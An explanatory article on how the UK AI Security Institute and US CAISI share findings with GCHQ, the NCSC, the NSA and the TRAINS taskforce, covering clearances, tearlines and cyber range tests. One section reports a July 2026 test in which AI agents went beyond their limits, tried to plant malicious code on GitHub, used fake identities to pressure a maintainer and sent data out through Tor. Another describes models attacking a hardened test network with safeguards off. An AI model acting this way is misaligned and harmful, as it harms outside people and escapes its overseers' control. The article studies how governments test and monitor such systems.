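# Intelligence sharing between civilian AI institutes and national security agencies

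## Institutes, agencies and secret information

Civilian AI institutes are government research bodies that test advanced AI systems and tell officials what dangers they find. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both exchange findings, staff and warnings with intelligence and cyber agencies, including Britain's GCHQ and the US National Security Agency (NSA). Fusion is a lasting arrangement in which the two sides pool information, staff or testing. Supporters point out that the institutes know what new AI models can do and the agencies know who might use them to do harm. Critics fear that secrecy will spread to the institutes, whose work depends on openness.

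### What each side knows

The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, access to leading models before their release, and "privileged access" to how companies develop them. It briefs policymakers in the UK and in allied governments.

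CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency of the US Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026); earlier documents use CAISI. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports. The new agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *frontier AI national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Those versions matter because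 when a model refuses to help with an attack, testers learn little about how much it could help someone who got past the refusal.

Institute staff work with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, before the public does. They hold unpublished test results, and developers tell them in confidence about methods and failures.

Agencies hold different information from the institutes. GCHQ and the NSA intercept foreign communications, and the NSA also protects the networks that carry American military and intelligence secrets. The NSA's AI Security Center works on protecting AI systems and studies threats to and from them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's public-facing arm, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body, deal with ordinary companies under attack. Between them, these agencies can learn which foreign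 groups are looking for which weaknesses, whose systems already have intruders in them, and what other governments are building.

Judging a threat requires knowing both what AI models can do and what attackers want and are able to do. Tests of one model can reveal dozens of worrying abilities, but testers who know nothing about real attackers have to guess which ones matter. An agency may know the attackers but not the models. A foreign group that wants to do damage but lacks the skill is a low priority until a public model supplies it, and intercepts of the group's messages won't reveal in advance when that will happen. NIST has accepted the need for both kinds of knowledge in its hiring. In its advert for a CAISI cyber specialist, it asks for someone to match tests to high-priority threats and says the duties require "immediate access to classified intelligence".

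### Classified information and clearances

The state restricts classified information to cleared people who need it for their work, and some leaks carry criminal penalties. Britain has three levels, which the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* defines by the harm that exposure would do. OFFICIAL covers most government business. SECRET is for material whose exposure could threaten life or seriously damage national security, and TOP SECRET is for material whose exposure could do exceptionally grave damage. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Much American intelligence, including many intercepted communications, is also labelled sensitive compartmented information (SCI), and even people with a Top Secret clearance need separate approval to see it.

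A security clearance is official permission, given after vetting, to see classified information up to a stated level. In Britain a Security Check (SC) allows regular access to SECRET material and supervised access to TOP SECRET. Vetting staff look at criminal records, MI5's files and the applicant's credit history. Developed Vetting (DV) allows regular access to TOP SECRET and is much more intrusive. The Institute for Government's *Government security vetting* describes a full review of finances, a long interview that covers relationships and drug use, and conversations with people who know the applicant well. The main American clearances are Secret and Top Secret, and "TS/SCI" in a job advert means Top Secret with access to compartments.

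The need-to-know rule limits access to each document to people whose work requires it, so even someone at AISI with DV clearance can't read GCHQ's reports out of general interest. British policy also recognises a "need-to-share", on the ground that information is useless to people who never get it. The organisation that created a document still controls it, and only that organisation can change its classification, though a reader may challenge the classification with a reasoned argument.

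Physical security rules also make sharing harder. SECRET and TOP SECRET files are kept on separate secure networks, and in Britain discussing them outside a designated area is a security breach. American staff read sensitive compartmented information (SCI) in specially built rooms where they can't bring a phone. An engineer who tests models on ordinary cloud computers has to leave that work, go to such a room, and come back without notes.

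In many cases, agencies can share a secret report only as a sanitised version, rewritten at a less restricted level with sources and methods removed. American agencies call this version a tearline. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets the rules. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed it as in force in April 2026. Agencies should normally issue a tearline with any report that contains threat information. If they haven't, a recipient can ask for one. The agency should reply to a routine request within seven days, and within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. It may leave out compartmented information, anything that identifies a source, and anything a foreign government supplied on restrictive terms. If it refuses a request, it has to give a reason, and the requester can appeal to the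 head of the agency.

The system for requesting tearlines is better than outsiders might expect, with deadlines and an appeal, but it serves bodies like CAISI less well. People request a tearline when they know that a report exists, and an institute outside the intelligence community often won't know. Only the head of an intelligence agency can take an unresolved dispute to the Director, so a civilian institute would also need an agency head to do so on its behalf.

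### Vetting times and nationality rules

Getting staff cleared takes months. For American defence contractors, a first Top Secret clearance took an average of 243 days in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, and a first Secret clearance took 197, according to the recruitment site ClearanceJobs. In both cases the final decision took longer than any other stage, including the investigation. Figures for the whole government are somewhat lower. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* gives 205 days for Top Secret and 104 for Secret in the first quarter. Officials later restated the Secret figure as 92 without explanation.

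The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives much shorter times of 60 days and 40 days, but these cover only the investigation, and only the fastest 90% of cases. The council estimates from incomplete data that about 80% of new staff start work on a preliminary decision. It also reports that end-to-end times have improved since fiscal 2025, whereas GAO, Congress's auditor, found that waits for a first Top Secret clearance grew from fiscal 2022 to 2025. GAO has also found errors in the official timeliness statistics, so seven or eight months is a reasonable but uncertain working figure for Top Secret.

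British clearance times are harder to establish because the government publishes targets but not detailed results. The vetting service aims to finish 85% of DV cases within 95 days, according to *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024) from ONR, the nuclear regulator. ONR then allows itself up to 95 more days for its own part of the process, which helps to explain why the Institute for Government warns that DV can take over six months. Across all clearance levels, the Home Office's *How long will it take to process my security clearance application?* gives 38 calendar days for three out of four cases. The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the service was meeting all its targets by late 2025 (Jarvis (2025), in *United Kingdom Security Vetting*). He was asked the next spring for the longest waits but declined to give them on security grounds (Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*).

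AI companies release new flagship models several times a year, so a researcher who applies for a Top Secret clearance on joining an institute may get it after the model they came to test is out of date.

Nationality lengthens the wait for access to secret information for some people and rules it out for others. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. But it tells applicants that Security Check (SC) clearance usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and Developed Vetting (DV) at least ten. A researcher who moved to London in 2026 could test unreleased models at once, apply for SC in about 2028, and apply for DV in about 2036. Even then, they would normally be unable to read documents marked UK EYES ONLY, because that marking restricts access by nationality, not clearance. AISI accommodates such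 researchers by requiring little vetting. Under its 2026 advert *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, recruits need only a basic check, though AISI strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorist check. As a result, some of the people who understand the models best can't read the intelligence, and a smaller cleared group has to relay questions and answers.

CAISI has taken the other approach, restricting who can apply. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* limited a research scientist post in December 2025 to US citizens and required the cyber specialist to hold a current TS/SCI clearance before applying. This avoids the wait for clearance, but it rules out most of the world's AI researchers and favours people who have already done classified work. The rest of NIST has relied heavily on foreign visitors, and early in 2026 its managers told them verbally that their stay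 was limited to three years. In March the acting director wrote that no such limit existed, but some visitors were leaving anyway (Boulder Reporting Lab, 2026).

### Three degrees of fusion

The loosest form of fusion is liaison, in which the institute and the agency keep separate staff, files and superiors, and named contacts pass findings between them. Liaison requires few resources and leaves the institute independent, but it works only if someone on one side recognises what the other side would want to know.

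In joint teams or joint testing, staff from institutes and agencies work on the same problem. The American example is TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce that CAISI chairs. Its first members included the NSA, CISA and the Energy Department's laboratories, and it had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members develop tests together and carry out joint red-teaming, in which staff act as attackers.

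Under agency control, the agency decides what to test and who sees the results, and the civilian institute advises at most. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, comes close to this for cyber testing. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and lists the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, among those to consult. CAISI keeps its own agreements with developers, so the order moves only one kind of testing, not the whole institute.

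### An invented example: the water company's controller

The following case is hypothetical but uses American rules. An institute tests an unreleased model and finds that it can write working attacks on an industrial controller, a small computer that opens valves and starts pumps. Meanwhile, an agency has intercepted messages in which a foreign group discusses the same controller and the towns whose water companies use it. A warning that combines these two facts can stall in seven places before it reaches a company that could act on it.

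1. **Noticing.** The controller is one line in a table of several hundred test results. Testers who have no idea that anyone is after it may mark the result as minor and file it.
2. **Leaving the institute.** The model belongs to a company that shared it in confidence. The institute's lawyers may want the company's consent before the result goes anywhere, and statutes may limit what can go. The company is three weeks from launch and in no hurry.
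3. **Finding the right desk.** The result arrives with the agency's AI specialists. The analysts who follow the foreign group work elsewhere, in a compartment those specialists can't enter. Both facts are now in one building, and they may still never meet.
4. **Asking a question back.** An analyst does spot the match, and needs to know whether the attack works on the older version of the controller that the towns use. The tester who could answer joined last month and has no clearance. The question itself would give away what the group is interested in. A cleared colleague can put it in disguised form, if the institute has one.
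5. **Release.** A cleared member of the institute's staff asks for an urgent tearline, which should bring a reply within 24 hours. But the intercept came from an ally, on condition that nobody else see it, so the ally has to agree. The agency also worries that the group will read the public warning and realise that someone is reading its messages. It may refuse.
6. **Wording.** The draft names the controller, the version and the setting to change. After review it advises operators of industrial equipment to remain vigilant. Every rule has been followed and the water company has learned nothing.
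7. **Delivery.** CISA sends the warning out, or it goes through the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the June order also calls for, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. At the water company it lands in a general mailbox. The engineer who finally reads it can't install a fix until the pumps next stop for maintenance, but can take the controller off the internet that afternoon.

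The engineer needed to know only the make, the version and that the matter was urgent. The message did not need to mention the intercept or the model, which is why a good sanitised version is worth so much effort.

The degree of fusion changes which of these stalls are likely. With liaison alone, all seven remain. Joint testing helps most with noticing, finding the right desk and asking questions back, since an analyst who knew about the group could have put the controller on the test list. It helps much less with release and wording, which the originator still decides. Agency control further shortens the path inside government but can lengthen the path out of it. While the test result was unclassified, the institute could have telephoned the controller's manufacturer with the developer's consent, without mentioning any foreign group. Once the result itself is secret, that call also needs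 permission.

### Two dangers

One danger is that two organisations each hold half of a warning but never combine them, because each half looks unimportant to the people who hold it. Officials usually have in mind American agencies' failure to share what they knew before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The other danger is that a civilian institute loses its openness, and with it the trust of people who can choose whether to deal with it. Developers share models and bad news with AISI and CAISI largely by agreement. They may stop disclosing dangers and failures they could have kept to themselves if they think that everything they say reaches a spy agency. Outside researchers can check an institute's work only if it publishes. By November 2026 CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and PBS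 News reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The pressure came from the White House and not from an intelligence agency, so this is weak evidence about the effects of merging institutes with intelligence agencies, but it does show that an institute can stop publishing without any change in the law.

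## The UK AI Security Institute, GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre

Cooperation between AISI and Britain's intelligence agencies began as liaison and has grown into joint work on testing, at least for cyber attacks. AISI is still a civilian body, but senior intelligence officials advised it from its first months, and the NCSC now helps design AISI's hardest cyber tests.

### From taskforce to security institute

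AISI began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million and the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. The taskforce introduced its advisory board in its first progress report that September. Members included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security; and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. In November, Rishi Sunak's government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

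On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, would help to assess the risks of frontier models. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also build on the NCSC's expertise and work with "the national security community", a phrase that covers the intelligence agencies without naming them.

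Kyle said the institute's work would not change, while Hogarth, in the same announcement, spoke of a "deepening partnership" with the national security community. The government also ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, which critics saw as a loss. Most of the announcement described plans, so it doesn't show what Dstl or the Home Office later did. The partnership with the NCSC is easier to trace because both organisations have since published work from it.

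AISI grew closer still to GCHQ for a time when Adam Beaumont, who had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, served as interim director. GCHQ requires Developed Vetting of its staff, so Beaumont's job there had given him access to material most of AISI's researchers can't see. The present directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. De Zoete has a more political background, having advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street. A director's old contacts can make sharing much easier, but AISI loses them when the director leaves.

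### How the two sides join

AISI measures how well models can carry out cyber attacks by building ranges, which are practice networks that an AI agent has to break into from start to finish. The NCSC collects reports of real attacks from companies and public bodies, advises them on defence and forecasts future threats. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* looks ahead to 2028.

Because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, its analysts can draw on secret intelligence and then write for the public. In the water company example, an American warning had to pass from an intelligence agency to CISA, a separate civilian body. In Britain, much of that route is inside one organisation, which should make it shorter. The arrangement also means that any test result AISI shares with the NCSC goes to part of an intelligence agency.

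Staff movement is the hardest link to trace. The number of AISI staff cleared to discuss intelligence isn't public, nor is the number on loan from GCHQ. Beaumont's career is the clearest documented case.

Joint research runs partly through the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government announced in November 2024 with £8.22 million of initial funding. Its partners include AISI, GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. They study attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems. Universities are useful partners because much of this research doesn't require secret information. An academic can show how to corrupt a model's training data without knowing which foreign government is trying to do it. But LASR's existence is weak evidence that agencies and institutes share warnings, since partners can do research together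 for years without passing on an urgent finding.

Joint assessment is where the public record is best, and the fullest example dates from the last weeks of 2026.

### The Zero Energy tests

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. Zero Energy is the hardest so far. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

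The range simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American firm SpecterOps helped AISI build the range and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The network has three Active Directory forests, one each for the company's general business, network management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for controlling who can log in to what. A forest is a self-contained installation of it, so an intruder who takes over one shouldn't automatically get the others. The defences include a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each computer for signs of attack. AISI planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy.

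Each model started with no login details, on a machine that had standard hacking tools and could reach the network. It had to take control of the research domain by recovering the password hash of the built-in administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker can often use this kind to log in to Windows systems without learning the password. AISI gave the models the objective but no further guidance.

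| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI released all three models between July and November 2026, so the success rate rose from zero to 100% in about four months. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its ranges before. De Zoete wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

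The test conditions limit the results more than the small number of runs does, though twelve successes in twelve runs would still be consistent with a true success rate of about 78%. AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off. No security staff were watching the network, so the results don't show whether a model could have escaped notice. AISI also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature meant to prevent theft of stored login secrets, because it worked badly on the nested virtual machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud login services or real users. It also lacked the forgotten old equipment found in most companies, though its absence probably made the attack harder.

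The most awkward flaw was a misconfigured router in the range. It let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. They still had to get past strong internal defences without login details, but the test is poor evidence of how well a model can get through a company's outer network defences, which matters for the advice that followed.

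### From test result to public advice

OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model a few days later. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability on its own scale, and AISI said its results supported that rating. On 1 December AISI published its results and the NCSC published its advice. Customers had access to the model, with its safeguards on, for about two weeks before this public warning.

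The NCSC's staff knew the range because they had helped to review it, and they must have seen the results before 1 December to have advice ready that day. Neither organisation has said when AISI shared the results, but in AISI's post the words "National Cyber Security Centre" link, apparently by mistake, to an internal draft whose file name suggests a date of 23 November. If that reading is right, AISI was drafting its account within ten days of the last test, which is quick for a government body but slow compared with the five hours a model needs.

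Peter Haigh wrote the NCSC's advice, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes it in detail. The NCSC warned readers not to treat the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic government-backed standards such as Cyber Essentials. It thought defenders could probably detect such attacks.

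AISI could not have reached those judgements from its range alone, because they depend on knowing how well real British networks are defended, which is the NCSC's area of expertise. Information also went from AISI to the NCSC. AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, are four to six months behind the best closed ones. The NCSC concluded from this that comparable hacking ability would probably reach open models during 2027. A lag of four to six months from November 2026 would put it between March and May.

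The NCSC then told technical teams what to do, in order of priority:

1. Take anything off the internet that doesn't need to be there, and patch the rest within hours, not days.
2. Replace or disconnect old systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. Until then, assume that an intruder may already be inside.
3. Strengthen everything else, with passkeys, tested backups and rehearsals for an attack.

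It added that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

The first priority concerns the outer edge of the network, the part of Zero Energy that the router mistake let the models bypass. The advice is still sensible, because attackers do come in through exposed systems. But the case for putting the edge first has to rest on the NCSC's knowledge of real intrusions. The range results made the recommendations urgent, but the NCSC acknowledged that they weren't new, and most of their content came from that earlier knowledge.

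This warning had an easier route than the water company's, which could stall in seven places. AISI produced the result on its own systems from a commercial model, so nobody had to remove a secret source before publishing. The NCSC had helped with the range and already knew why the result mattered. The warning also named no foreign group or particular target. Zero Energy shows that the British arrangement can deliver a general warning quickly, but not how the same people would handle one that depended on an intercepted message.

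### The letter to the Prime Minister

Two days before the Zero Energy results came out, AISI's directors told the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

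Burnham read two passages of the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, and his office published the letter the same day. Neither passage concerns GCHQ or the NCSC, but Burnham raised the agencies himself, as the MP Liam Byrne recorded in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. He linked the figure to a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, in which he said there was evidence that AI had helped the attackers.

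For that to be true, November's count must have been more than six times the monthly average for the previous six months. Burnham gave no totals, so his description would fit two reports in six months and three in November, or two hundred in six months and three hundred in November. He didn't say what counts as AI-assisted or who decides. Victims may also have become more likely to suspect AI and report it.

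The count and the letter also concern different dangers. Reports to the NCSC show criminals or foreign states using AI as a tool. The directors warned mainly that people might lose the ability to control AI systems, which a count of ordinary attacks cannot confirm. Burnham could use both in one answer because a civilian institute had written its warning in a form he could publish and the NCSC was willing to release its figure.

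### The July incident and the October measures

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in a routine AISI cyber test went beyond their instructions and took harmful action against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

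In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters and had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. Its security team noticed on 28 July, when data began leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

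AISI said in its report that it had notified GitHub, worked with GitHub to alert the users involved, and contacted "other affected parties". It did not list the NCSC among those it had told, although it recommended the NCSC's guidance and free Early Warning service to readers. It also planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

AISI made the incident public on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily. By the next morning, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had commented on it. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes him as saying that detection after the fact "will not be enough". The speed of his comment suggests that AISI had warned the NCSC in advance, but he could also have read the report after it was published.

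The NCSC's part in the repairs is better documented. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describes how AISI, with the NCSC's support, tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring of tests, and reconsidered how it designed them. AISI was then able to resume most of its testing. The NCSC therefore knew of the incident within eight days of its discovery and helped to fix the causes. It remains unknown whether AISI reported the incident to the NCSC on 28 July, when a warning might have helped the NCSC to look for the same behaviour elsewhere.

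On 12 October the government announced broader plans in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued jointly by the Cabinet Office, AISI and the NCSC. It described work by AISI and the NCSC on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Officials worried that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. They also promised to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, possibly through changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules.

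Little of this had taken effect. The government said that work on incident response was under way, but it published no plan or timetable and didn't say who would be in charge in an emergency. It said only that it would consider the reporting of near misses, and left the details for talks with Parliament, technical experts and operators. The announcement did report results from separate work, two pilots in which AI had helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems.

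AISI's July incident would be a good test of any reporting rule. It caused no known harm, so a rule that covered only harmful incidents would miss it. It began inside a government body, though people usually imagine a company reporting to the state. It also involved at least four organisations, AISI, GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI, and each held some of the evidence. A useful rule would specify which of them reports, to whom and how soon.

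### The case for publishing beside secret work

The best argument for the British model is that AISI has kept publishing while working with part of an intelligence agency. Between August and December 2026 it released its incident report, its account of the repairs, its directors' letter, and the Zero Energy results with a technical report. In October it also published a study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack on the software project (AISI, 2026). Over roughly the same period, its American counterpart stopped publishing research.

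This division of labour makes it easier to publish findings. Most of AISI's researchers work on unclassified systems with models that companies sell or are about to sell, so they can write up a result before anyone adds secret information to it. The NCSC can then compare that result with what GCHQ knows and publish its own advice. Neither has to wait until the other's most sensitive material can be published. A test designed inside GCHQ would start out secret, and someone would have to argue for releasing it.

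The Zero Energy report is only modest evidence for this argument, because publishing it suited both AISI, which could show the value of its tests, and the NCSC, which wanted companies to act. The July incident is a harder case, since AISI had to admit that it had left internet access too open and failed to update an old judgement about risk. But the incident would have been difficult to keep secret, because the malicious code was on a public website, a maintainer had already challenged it, and GitHub had to know. A stronger test would be an important finding that GCHQ wanted to keep quiet and that outsiders had no other way to discover. If there has been one, the public record doesn't show how it turned out.

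### What outsiders cannot check

Readers can't see what AISI holds back, so they can't tell whether its published results are typical or how many findings it shares privately with the agencies. Readers also can't tell whether intelligence influences which tests AISI runs. If GCHQ knew that a hostile state was interested in a certain kind of attack, AISI could usefully test models for it, and both organisations would have good reason not to explain why.

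An AI model under test could find a software flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about. AISI says the models on the Zero Energy range did original security research, and the range ran real Microsoft software. Reporting a flaw would protect everyone who uses the software, but GCHQ breaks into foreign systems as well as defending British ones, and it might want to keep the flaw secret for its own use. GCHQ has a process for making such decisions, which it first described publicly in 2018. The decisions are normally secret, so an AISI researcher who helped find a flaw might never learn whether anyone fixed it.

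Official oversight of the relationship between AISI and GCHQ is partial. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can question GCHQ in private, but AISI answers to a different minister and committee. Freedom of information law exempts material that GCHQ supplies, even when AISI holds a copy. Journalists can therefore ask AISI how it spends its budget, but they are unlikely to get its correspondence with GCHQ.

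Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. AISI depends on developers for early access to their models, including versions without safeguards. The public can't tell whether the terms of access allow NCSC staff to use those versions, or whether results that go to the NCSC for defence can pass to the parts of GCHQ that carry out attacks. Developers have the most immediate reason to care about both questions, and could ask for answers before handing over their next models.

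## The US TRAINS taskforce and shared testing

AISI works mainly with one cyber agency, but CAISI, its American counterpart, has to work with many agencies because the US government's experts on hacking, nuclear weapons and disease are in different departments. CAISI and these agencies test AI models together through the TRAINS taskforce. CAISI chairs the taskforce, although it is a small civilian office that can't compel a developer or another agency to do anything.

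### Why a civilian institute has the chair

A month before TRAINS was formed, President Joe Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, the government's main point of contact for AI developers. Private companies were building the most capable models, so officials could test an unreleased model only if its developer agreed. CAISI would arrange these voluntary tests. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, CAISI would tell the developer.

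A spy agency would have been an awkward choice for that job. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so a company that showed it an unreleased model would have to wonder what else the agency might do with it. NIST has worked with industry on measurement and standards for more than a century, and it neither regulates AI companies nor collects intelligence. Many tests of AI models need no classified information, so researchers without security clearances can run them.

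Biden also directed CAISI not to judge whether models suited the government's own national security work, because the agencies that wanted to use a model would judge that themselves. In principle, a company could therefore show CAISI its model's failures without hurting its bid for a military contract.

One argument against keeping CAISI in the Commerce Department is that the department's main purpose, promoting economic growth, can conflict with finding fault in the products of some of America's most valuable companies. Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department for this reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Energy Department looks like the strongest candidate because it already has secure laboratories and supercomputers. The Defense Department is a large customer of AI companies, and moving CAISI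 there would undo the separation Biden wanted.

### Who tests what

Biden divided the testing by subject, and by whether it needed secret information.

| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | CAISI | NSA |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department |
| Chemical and biological weapons | CAISI | Energy Department pilot, after joint planning with CAISI and Homeland Security |
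| Models acting on their own | CAISI | none named |

The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop fast classified tests of how much a model could speed up cyber attacks. The Energy Department had the same time to prepare tests of models' nuclear risks, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA then had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Where appropriate, it was also to test versions that had been trained further, since a determined attacker might do the same.

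Biden was more cautious about classified chemical and biological tests. Officials first had to write a plan and consider how to stop anyone mistaking the tests for weapons research, since a secret laboratory that checks whether AI can help make a pathogen looks much like one trying to make it when seen from outside.

Every agency that tested a model had to send CAISI the results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. Both the deadline and the exception weaken the requirement. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra a few days after AISI finished testing it, so results that took 30 days to arrive could easily come after the launch. If the NSA's findings were classified, only CAISI's cleared staff could read them.

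All the testing deadlines fell after Biden left office in January 2025. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day, and the memorandum's standing has been unclear since. In practice, much of the division of work has survived. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed cyber, chemical and biological tests as CAISI's national security work, which leaves nuclear testing with the Energy Department. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has kept CAISI as the main contact for developers. The biggest change is in classified cyber testing, where Trump's Executive Order 14409 left CAISI's parent body with only a consulting role.

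### Who sits on the taskforce

CAISI announced TRAINS on 20 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* noted doubts about whether the institute would survive, since Trump planned to repeal the executive order behind it. Both the institute and TRAINS continued, though the institute was renamed.

The first members brought very different kinds of knowledge:

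- **The Defense Department** sent the NSA, which follows foreign hackers, and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which helps the armed forces to adopt AI.
- **The Energy Department** brought ten national laboratories. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design nuclear weapons. Oak Ridge and Argonne run some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and Idaho studies reactors and the security of industrial controllers.
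- **The Department of Homeland Security** brought CISA, which can warn ordinary companies.
- **The National Institutes of Health** brought biologists and medical researchers, who can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen would work.

These members could help the water company in the earlier example. Idaho's engineers would recognise the controller, the NSA might know who was interested in it, and CISA could reach the company. But the NSA's representative would still need permission to mention the foreign group to the others.

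It is unclear how much the taskforce has grown. On 27 March 2026, NIST's slides listed six current members, all of which had been there from the start: CAISI, the NSA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security. Less than six weeks later, NIST wrote that TRAINS included participants from more than ten agencies, but did not name the additional ones. Several agencies may have joined in April, or NIST may have begun to count bodies such as CISA separately from their parent departments.

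One goal in the slides is to give findings to the national security community "for use in their mission space". CISA's mission is defence, but the NSA's also includes breaking into foreign systems, and a result showing how to get past a model's safeguards could be useful for that too. The slides don't explain which findings go to which members, so Biden's separation between testing models and using them may be weaker in practice than as written.

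### From agreement to result

A test begins with a memorandum of understanding between CAISI and the developer. According to NIST, these agreements give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release and let the two sides exchange results in confidence. The developer also waives its terms of service, which would otherwise forbid the testers from attacking the model's safeguards.

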